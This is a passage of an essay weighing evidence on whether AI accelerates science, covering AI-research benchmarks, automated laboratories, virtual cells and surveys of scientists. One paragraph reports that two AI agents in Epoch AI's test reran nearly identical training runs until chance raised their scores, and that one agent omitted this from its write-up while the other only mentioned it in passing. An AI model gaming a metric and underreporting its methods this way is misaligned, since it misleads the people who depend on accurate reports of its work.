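Neither the AI models nor the experts invented much in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72 percent of them combined known techniques. Combining known techniques may be the sensible approach given 40 hours of computing.

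Epoch AI therefore gave agents far more computing power and asked them to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for the task. The standard for comparison was a recent method developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper about that method or had internet access.

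Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch AI corrected for how much the technique slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both AIs also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone would have to check work like this closely, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

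The test's main weakness is that it compares AI with one published success. Human researchers also try many training methods that fail, and Epoch AI did not ask a human team to invent a method with the same budget. A result of 15 percent is poor, but nobody knows what a typical human team would have scored.

Anthropic had more success with a related task. It reports on its Alignment Science Blog that AI agents developed training methods to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Researchers' ideas are probably easier to beat than a finished method that was good enough to publish.

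In both cases the agents could measure whether a new method improved the score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional computing to write a publishable paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1.

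The agents did all the engineering without help and had good ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the work by members of the team, reports that the reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive. Several closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents quickly rejected their ideas after inadequate tests on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Even their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

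Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is unreliable too: a new committee would reject about half of the papers accepted at this conference. Still, both rejections were clear, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions.

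Stronger models have appeared since these tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Two cases from biology

Google's Co-Scientist proposes, criticizes and ranks hypotheses, and biologists have compared some of them with laboratory results. In a test on antibiotic resistance, its top-ranked hypothesis was that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. This matched Penadés's unpublished result so closely that he suspected somebody had broken into his computer. He emailed Google, which confirmed that the system had not had access to his work.

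Google DeepMind also describes a test by Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two drugs, drawing on the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate, while neither of Peltz's helped.

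A single case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, especially when the company that built the system chooses which cases to describe. The antibiotic case is the more impressive, because resistance might spread in many ways and a lucky guess is unlikely to have been ranked first. But published papers may have contained clues. It is also unclear how many other scientists asked Co-Scientist a question they had already answered and got a wrong reply.

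Luck could more easily explain the liver result. Two of the five drugs worked, and both were among Co-Scientist's three. That would happen by chance 30 percent of the time. Peltz was also only one expert, and a drug that works in liver cells may still fail in patients.

DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test in the laboratory. The successes therefore also reflect some human judgment. To estimate a success rate, testers would have to fix a list of questions in advance, ask several experts to answer the same questions, and test every proposal.

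### Why the tests disagree

AI comes out ahead of experts in one test and fails completely in another. The table shows how the conditions differed.

| Test | Length of the task | Feedback during the work | Result for the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | About a day or less for an expert | No score, but one right answer | 49 of 50 correct |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Up to 5 days | A score after each experiment | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
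| Owen and Bye | 3,000 GPU-hours | A score that varied by chance | 15 percent of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 6 days for the AI, months for the authors | Criticism from other AIs | Both papers rejected |

Task length explains some of this. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The kind of work explains more. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

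Length also can't explain why Opus 4.8 did so much better in one test than in another. In TasteVal, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, close enough that the difference could be due to chance. It had about as many days to work in Kirgis and colleagues' test, but it wrote both of the papers that reviewers rejected there.

Prior knowledge helps explain the success in physics. Astra and Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that both had memorized much of the literature. Such knowledge helps greatly when a problem requires adapting a known method. But it was not enough in Epoch AI's test, where two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, had probably learned about the human method during training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results, and Astra did better but still did not match it.

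Scoring is probably the best explanation. For four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the AI, so it had to work out whether it was making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, but it fits the other results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what counted as good evidence, and they decided badly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tasks with a clear pass or fail, and therefore overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research.

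The apparent pace of progress can also depend on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency with which the best models in TasteVal reach a good result has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### Agent workdays and actual progress

The amount of work AI does is easier to count than the progress it makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method. In the six months to July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

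By October, the figure had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to the Russian news site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), though OpenAI may have counted differently. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team. If they are right, six people with agents can do about as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Treating an agent's workday as equal to a person's would instead suggest more than a fourfold gain, even in August.

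The quality of OpenAI's models has risen less dramatically than agent use. On an internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, progress since August 2025 has averaged 16.4 points a year. That is about 17 percent higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14, which starts in late 2024. Because the two figures cover different periods, the gap may not reflect agents at all. Much of the growth in agent use is recent, and its effects may not have reached finished models yet.

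OpenAI itself expects progress to lag behind its measures of activity. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, as in the weak-link models. Computing power may also run short. For now, choosing ideas seems to be one of the tasks that are hard to automate. Staff told the company that the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people. One believed people were better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

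## Automated laboratories and simulated biology

AI could reduce the wait for slow experiments by directing robots that run many more of them, or by predicting results well enough that scientists need fewer.

### Robots in a loop

An automated laboratory works in a closed loop. Software proposes a batch of experiments, robots run them, instruments measure the results, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next batch. These loops existed before today's AI agents. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), language models make the planning more flexible, but they still depend on the robotics and instruments that engineers have to build.

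More robots raise throughput but do not shorten any single experiment. Suppose a team wants to find the smallest dose of a compound that kills a cell culture, and has 10,000 doses to choose from. Each culture needs five days, and each robot tests one dose per round. A single robot can test the middle dose, rule out half of the possibilities, and then repeat the process with the other half. It needs 14 rounds. With 100 robots, the team can test 100 evenly spaced doses at once. That leaves at most 100 possibilities, and a second round finds the answer. In general, the number of rounds is the smallest n for which

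(robots + 1)^n ≥ 10,000

| Robots | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 70 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 5 |

A hundred robots finish seven times faster than one, but adding 900 more saves no further time. Better reasoning could help more than adding robots. If an AI could work out from earlier studies that only 100 of the doses were plausible, 100 robots would need one round instead of two. A test that produced results in one day would cut the two rounds from ten days to two. Real measurements are noisy, so a team would also use spare robots to repeat them, which makes extra robots somewhat more valuable than the table suggests.

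### What automated laboratories have achieved

OpenAI has worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company whose robotic laboratory in Boston can be run remotely. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the AI model GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA, salts and an energy source. These ingredients affect one another, so nobody can find the best mixture by adjusting each one separately.

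In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report, and produced 27 percent more protein per liter. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory held the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in the Scientific American article *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

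Biology caused little of the delay. The mixtures generally had to incubate for 20 hours, so six rounds required about five days of incubation. The rest of the six months was spent running up to 146 plates of samples per round, obtaining new ingredients and fixing problems. The last three rounds took only two months. Much of the time outside incubation therefore looks avoidable, and a better-run laboratory might do the same work in weeks.

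GPT-5's contribution is harder to determine. Before the fourth round, the team improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 a computer and internet access, and showed it the paper describing Jewett's recipe. Results then improved sharply, but because the team made all these changes together, nobody can separate their effects. Judging by the prices in the paper, the cost of a liter of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and roughly five sixths of that drop came from using less extract and DNA than Jewett's recipe did. GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, because the standard protocol fixed them, but it did find mixtures that made more protein from less of the expensive material. Before it saw Jewett's paper, it had also suggested several of the ingredients that made his recipe cheap.

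Smith and colleagues compared their result with the published figure for Jewett's recipe rather than running that recipe on their own equipment. When they used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the method still has to be shown to work on other proteins.

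Lila Sciences, a company in Massachusetts, has applied the same approach to a medical problem. Messenger RNA carries instructions for making a protein, but cells destroy it within minutes or hours. *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that the company's AI and robots have designed, made and tested over 950,000 messenger RNA sequences in living cells. One design still produced as much of a blood-stimulating hormone on day 15 as a benchmark sequence did on day 2.

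Three of the company's scientists then used the platform to design a CAR-T therapy, which directs immune cells to destroy other cells. None of them had worked on CAR-T before. In under six months they went from a design to tests in cells, mice and monkeys. The therapy was meant to remove B cells, a type of white blood cell. In the monkeys, B cells stayed near zero for a week and recovered to 45 percent of their original level by day 14, compared with 146 percent with a competitor's design. Lila estimates that the project cost a tenth of the usual amount for such work.

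This is better evidence for the optimists than the protein result, because the six months include animal studies. It suggests that much of the time usually spent before human trials goes to weak candidates and to passing work between teams, and that a small group can avoid both. But it is one project, and Lila could compare its designs only with sequences that rivals had published, which may not be the rivals' best. Lila has not yet shown that the therapy works in people.

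Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have automated a longer chain of work. Their system, AutoDNA, searches the literature, chooses chemicals, writes code for more than 20 types of instrument and adjusts its plan to the results. 中村's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026) reports that it stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error, using 11,382 machine operations. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that the system ran several protocols together 3.2 times faster, and that its yields in making DNA matched those of expert-optimized methods. The AI therefore saved time and labor, but it did not improve on the experts' chemistry in that test.

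### What robots still find hard

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes and bakes powders to make new materials, including some for batteries. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop all the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras from home and tries to fix the problem.

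The A-Lab has also had trouble identifying what it has made after an experiment. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They later corrected the paper, after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Making samples 100 times faster is much less useful if experts still need as long as before to identify each one.

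Robots also fail at steps that look simple. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AI agents that turn a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. In tests on five experiments, the robot always accepted the instructions for four and usually accepted them for the fifth, but it could fully carry out only two, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

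In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that so far laboratories can automate little beyond some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*, says that tasks requiring dexterity and experiments without a clear measure of progress are also hard to automate. Similarly, in the controlled tests of AI research, agents did best when they received a score. Albergotti expects humanoid robots to handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years, which would solve the dexterity problem but not the lack of a clear measure.

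Troubleshooting is hard to automate because the cause may lie outside the data. In the first round of the protein project, identical mixtures often gave very different results. GPT-5 commented on the variation in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then tested the ingredients by hand and found ways to stop some of them from clumping or dispensing unevenly. The staff also wrote all the programs that controlled the robots. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs had fundamental flaws, partly because software rejected impossible designs before they reached a robot.

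Somebody must also develop the test before robots can repeat it. Michelle Lee, who runs the automation company Medra, says in a company announcement that this often takes months. Medra has a system meant to develop tests too. If such systems work, automation will be useful for new questions as well as for running a known test thousands of times.

AI can also advise people who do experiments by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial, assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the main series of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical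 significance. Because the trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, it is weak evidence of how much current AI would help a trained biologist.

### Paying for more capacity

Automated laboratories need expensive equipment, and each experiment still costs money. Smith and colleagues report that most of this cost comes from chemicals and disposable supplies rather than staff. Running a hundred times as many experiments therefore requires far more money or much cheaper materials, which is one reason the team chose to make protein production cheaper.

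Investors and governments are paying for some of this growth. Lila is adding a 270,000-square-foot laboratory in Massachusetts that will run day and night. On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a project that will use Lila's laboratories to test coolants, fuels and other materials, according to Newsroom America. Periodic Labs, which plans automated laboratories for superconductors and other materials, raised $300 million in its first funding round (Maginative, *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*). A smaller company, Radical AI, can already make and analyze more than 25 metal alloys in a day (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*).

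Google DeepMind notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a national network of automated facilities. The company wants governments to go further and build central laboratories that any scientist can apply to use, as they already do with particle accelerators.

Automated laboratories can be built quickly. Medra says it took 77 days to build its San Francisco laboratory, which it calls the largest autonomous one in the US. If other companies can match that, construction will not limit the growth of automated laboratories for long. But most of their capacity is for materials, chemistry, molecules and cells, so they will do less for research that depends on animals or patients.

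### Predicting an experiment instead of running it

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a real cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the loss of a gene. Researchers train it on many examples of cells before and after such changes. Given a type of cell and a proposed change, it usually predicts how active each gene will become.

Simulating biology is attractive because nobody can run all the experiments. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs. A laboratory that switched off 10,000 pairs a day would need about 55 years to test them all in one type of cell. With an accurate model, researchers could search the pairs in far less time and choose a few to test.

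A model of an animal or a patient would also have to represent how a drug spreads through the body, how organs affect one another and how the response changes over months. To build one, researchers would need data on people given many different treatments, including ones that failed.

Large collections of existing data can't fully meet this need. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that such data show which things occur together but not which one causes the other. A gene that is unusually active in diseased cells may be causing the disease or reacting to it. To find out which, someone has to change the gene and see what happens.

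Much of the data from such experiments is also hard to use. *Airalogy* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory note that lists a cell type, a compound and a result but leaves out the dose. A person might remember the dose, but a model can't learn from it if nobody wrote it down. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from structures that biologists had recorded in a standard form. Automated laboratories could help because their software can record every dose and temperature, as well as the experiments that fail.

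### Virtual cells against simple arithmetic

The early results were poor. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (*Nature Methods*, 2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models already trained on data from large numbers of cells. One task used experiments in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on the results for the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs.

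The method used for comparison was deliberately simple. If raising gene A adds 2 units to some measurement and raising gene B adds 3, it predicts that raising both will add 5. It ignores any interaction between the two genes, which is what a biologist would most want to discover. All seven models still made larger errors than this method. In a second task, which involved altering genes whose alteration was not in the training data, none of the models consistently did better than a simple linear model or even than predicting the average response.

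More encouragingly, the linear model in the same paper made better predictions when it was given data from experiments that altered genes in another type of cell. Data from large collections of unaltered cells helped very little. This fits the argument by Tomašev and colleagues that models need data on the results of interventions, and it suggests that the problem was partly a lack of suitable data.

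Later work has partly reversed this conclusion. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released State, a model trained on data from over 100 million cells that researchers had altered with drugs, genetic changes or other signals. The institute reported that State distinguished the effects of different changes better than earlier models did. Miller and colleagues then argued in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) that some common measures barely distinguish a good prediction from the average response. On measures without this fault, deep-learning models did outperform simple baselines.

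The later results are a good reason not to treat the *Nature Methods* paper as proof that virtual cells can't work. But predicting better than an average is a low standard for a model meant to replace an experiment. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the model's value depends on its predictive validity for patients, which a benchmark of gene activity in cultured cells does not measure.

### Human tissue in the laboratory

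Researchers can also replace animals with living human tissue. An organoid is a small cluster of cells, grown from stem cells or a patient's own tissue, that copies some features of an organ. An organ chip keeps human cells in tiny channels, where fluid flows past them as blood would.

Some of these tests predict human results well for a narrow question. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers were already known. The chip flagged 87 percent of the harmful drugs and none of the safe ones. Many of those harmful drugs had reached human trials despite animal testing. In cancer, Vlachogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Patient-derived organoids model treatment response of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers*, grew organoids from patients' tumors and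 compared how the organoids and the patients responded to drugs. The patient responded in 88 percent of the cases where the organoid did, and in none of the cases where it did not.

Both studies are small, and the company that makes the liver chip ran the first. The chip also tests only one of the things that an animal study covers. It contains only liver cells, so it can't show that a drug damages the heart. Similarly, a tumor organoid without an immune system may give misleading results for a drug that works through immune cells. Chips and organoids don't necessarily save time either, since some organoids take months to mature. Their main advantage is that their results may apply to people better than animal results do, and the history of drug development suggests that this matters more than testing extra candidates.

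### How good a simulation has to be

An optimist can argue that the two approaches improve each other. Automated laboratories produce the data that virtual cells lack, and better virtual cells help to choose experiments that produce more useful data. Even an imperfect simulation can then save a lot of time. Lila's collection of tested RNA sequences grew about 17-fold in a year, and the company says its designs now start out strong enough to need fewer experiments.

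Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiments that each take five days, or 25 days in all. A team could run all five rounds in simulation and check only the final result in a real experiment. If the simulation is right 90 percent of the time at each step, it gets all five right 59 percent of the time. If the team starts again whenever the final check fails, it needs 1.7 real experiments on average, which take eight and a half days. The simulation saves time as long as it is right more than about 72 percent of the time at each step. At 50 percent, the team would need 32 attempts on average, so it would be faster to run the five real experiments.

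This calculation assumes that the simulation makes a different mistake each time. If it leaves out something important about the cell, running it again will repeat the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well without meeting the real goal. An agent that searches a million simulated drugs for the best score may find the one the simulation gets most wrong. They therefore want scientists to use simulations to filter ideas, not as equal replacements for experiments.

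This supports the skeptics, because researchers have to run slow biological experiments to check that a virtual cell still works each time they apply it to a new type of cell, a new class of drug or a longer period. But they don't have to check every prediction. If tests of 200 randomly chosen predictions show that a model is reliable for one kind of question, researchers can use it for thousands of similar ones. That would speed up research on familiar cells and drugs considerably, but the first project in an unfamiliar area would still have to wait for its experiments.

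## What surveys and publication data show about science so far

Some scientists already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK. They also studied about 15 million anonymized interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, and compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialized scientific models such as AlphaFold. Most of the team work for Google or Google DeepMind, and others are at MIT FutureTech or universities.

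### Seven hours a week

Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use AI every day. About three quarters said it saves them time, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those with a net saving averaged just under seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Almost 30 percent of it went into producing more, about a fifth into experiments and data collection, and another fifth into harder problems.

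Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven hours does what used to take 52, a gain of about 15 percent. That is a large gain for such a new technology, but far less than a tenfold speed-up.

Scientists also have to check the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. Researchers in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share on checking (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). In those fields, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment, so better models may not shorten the checking much.

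OpenAI's similar study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Respondents to a survey of 251 scientists estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. This is compatible with Google's much smaller figure. If AI doubles the speed of a task, a scientist who saves seven hours a week must be using it on tasks that would otherwise take 14 hours, while the other 38 hours of work go no faster.

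The two companies' records differ on what scientists mostly use AI for. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT, while data analysis and modeling was the largest category in Gemini, at 42 percent of research use. The companies may have attracted different users or sorted the messages differently.

### Where the bottleneck went

About 44 percent of the scientists in Google's survey said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. When asked what limited progress most, scientists most often chose physical experiments and data collection, but only 24 percent did so overall, and 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering. The sample included computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom never run a physical experiment.

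Both sides can use these results. An optimist can point out that a limit on research gave way within two years, which is what Amodei expects to happen repeatedly. A skeptic can reply that it was replaced by another limit, which involves equipment, animals and time.

The survey can't settle the argument, because a bottleneck can move whether output rises a little or a lot. Suppose two laboratories each produce ten testable ideas a month, and AI raises this to 120 each. They differ only in how many ideas they can test.

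| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas it can test each month | 12 | 100 |
| Ideas tested before AI | 10 | 10 |
| Ideas tested with AI | 12 | 100 |
| Increase in ideas tested | 1.2x | 10x |
| Monthly growth of the backlog | 108 | 20 |

The heads of both laboratories would truthfully report that their bottleneck had moved and their backlog had grown, even though laboratory A gained 20 percent and the other was radically transformed. To tell them apart, a survey would need a question about how many hypotheses each laboratory tested before and after it adopted AI. More than 80 percent of the scientists said that their output had risen over three years, but the modest saving in hours suggests that most are closer to laboratory A.

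The quality of the untested ideas also matters. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine it, but he suspects that many of the ideas deserve consideration. If one idea in ten is right, laboratory A will find about 1.2 correct ones a month by testing 12 at random. If AI could rank the backlog well enough that three in ten of the tested ideas were right, the laboratory would find 3.6 a month without buying equipment. A long list of ideas is therefore useful to a laboratory that can choose well from it, and Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help. Controlled tests support his view when AI could learn from each result before choosing again, but the support was weaker when it had to rank everything in advance.

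### Who answered and who asked

The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Nearly 93 percent of the sample used AI at least sometimes. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 58 percent of researchers in a 2025 global survey used AI in their work, up from 37 percent the year before. AI use has spread since then, and the two surveys cover different countries, but the panels may also explain some of the gap.

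The answers also rely on memory and guesswork. Scientists estimating how many hours AI saved have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. To say whether their backlog has grown, they have to remember how many untested ideas they had three years ago, because few laboratories keep a list. Even accurate answers would not show that AI caused these changes. US science has faced federal funding cuts, and a laboratory that lost two technicians would also have a growing backlog and a shortage of experiments.

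Google sells AI to scientists, so it benefits from a finding that AI saves them time. Some of the other results are less convenient, such as the time spent checking and the finding that AI steers many scientists toward safer projects. But a shortage of experiments is fairly convenient for a company whose products generate ideas, because the remaining problem then lies outside those products. Google DeepMind had already argued in July 2026, two months before the survey came out, that validation was the new bottleneck.

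OpenAI has the same interest, and its sample is even more selective, since every scientist in it had chosen to sign up for ChatGPT. To protect users' privacy, nobody at the company read the messages. An automated tool sorted them, and outside researchers objected that no person had checked its work, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026). In OpenAI's study, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is useful evidence of what enthusiastic users believe, but weak evidence of how fast discovery is going.

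I trust the direction of these findings more than their size. They fit what eight senior biomedical researchers told Hebenstreit and colleagues about how hard it is to speed up experiments.

### More papers, but perhaps not more progress

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that paper counts, though easier to check than memories, are a misleading measure of scientific progress. The numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially for decades, but breakthroughs have not kept pace, which they call the production-progress paradox. They argue that universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot, so scientists produce papers whether or not the papers advance the field. AI could widen the gap because it makes papers much easier to produce without necessarily making breakthroughs easier.

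They also expect AI to add errors, because scientists can now use methods they do not fully understand. They had previously collected more than 600 papers affected by mistakes in the use of machine learning. If other scientists build on such papers, or spend months discovering that the papers are wrong, extra output could slow a field down. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth repeats a comparison of extra output to widening a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

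The argument depends on how one measures progress. One method is to ask scientists to compare important discoveries from different decades. But the importance of older discoveries has had more time to become clear, and scientists learned about them from textbooks that had already left out the failures. Another method is to divide some result, such as new drugs or crop yields, by the money or number of researchers it took. The answer then depends on the result chosen. The number of new drugs per dollar, for instance, fell partly because each new drug had to compete with good existing drugs.

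A third method uses citations. The disruption index measures whether later scientists cite a paper instead of the earlier work it built on:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its sources. A score of 1 means the paper has replaced its sources, and −1 means every later paper that cites it also cites them. In a 2023 paper that Codreanu and colleagues cite, Park and colleagues found that average scores had fallen for decades.

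The index can fall even when science has not changed. If A is 20, B is 20 and C is 60, the score is 0. If scientists then start writing longer reference lists, and half of the papers in A add a citation to one of the older sources, A becomes 10, B becomes 30 and the score drops to −0.2, although the paper is just as original. Missing data can also distort the index. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and C are both zero, and the paper scores the maximum of 1 as long as it has been cited. Older records are more likely to be incomplete, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was.

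None of this proves that progress has kept up with the number of papers. Several imperfect measures, each with different faults, point to a slowdown. A real slowdown could have two explanations. One is that scientists publish too much for the sake of their careers, in which case making papers easier to produce will not help. The other is that the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work, in which case science needs much more research effort, which AI could supply. The growth models assume the second explanation, and Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize the first. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell from the number of papers how much each contributes.

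Their evidence is also about AI as scientists use it now, while the predictions they criticize, such as a century of progress in a decade, are mostly about much stronger AI. AI that could find the errors in a paper before publication would weaken their argument considerably, though it would do less to change a career system that rewards long publication lists.

### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature*, is the largest study of AI and publishing. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics, according to Physics World. The researchers used a language model to identify the papers that used AI. The model scored 0.875 when checked against papers labeled by experts, on a scale where 1 means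 no missed papers and no false alarms. The study's definition of AI includes several decades of machine learning as well as today's chatbots.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Yet AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics across science as a whole and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

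The threefold difference is almost certainly not the effect of AI alone. Scientists chose whether to use it, and those who did may already have been more ambitious, better funded or part of larger teams. Brown (2026) notes in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that the study compared them with similar researchers. But no such comparison can match people on everything that matters. Saving seven hours a week could not triple anyone's output. A machine-learning specialist may also be an author on many colleagues' papers without leading any of them.

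The narrowing is small, and the evidence for it has the same weakness, since the study examined existing papers and can't show that AI caused the pattern. WKMS (2026) reported this limitation along with an explanation from James Evans, one of the researchers. He thinks scientists are moving toward problems that AI tools can handle, which tend to be ones others have already explored. He worries that they will neglect new research on subjects such as rare diseases and water scarcity.

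Google's survey gives some independent support for this. Nearly half the scientists said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. But more than 60 percent said it had broadened research agendas or made them more ambitious. Codreanu suggests that AI makes it easier to find ideas from other disciplines, but that scientists choosing their next project still prefer one they expect to finish.

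If this pattern is real, it matters more for bottlenecks than a figure of 4.63 percent suggests. AI works best where data are plentiful, but some of the worst delays in biology come from measurements that nobody has made. Scientists who choose topics with plentiful data will publish more and leave those gaps unfilled. Amodei's case requires scientists to fill them, because it relies on new tools for measuring and changing living things. A field may also narrow for a while simply because researchers are using a good new instrument where it works.

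### A paper that nobody could check

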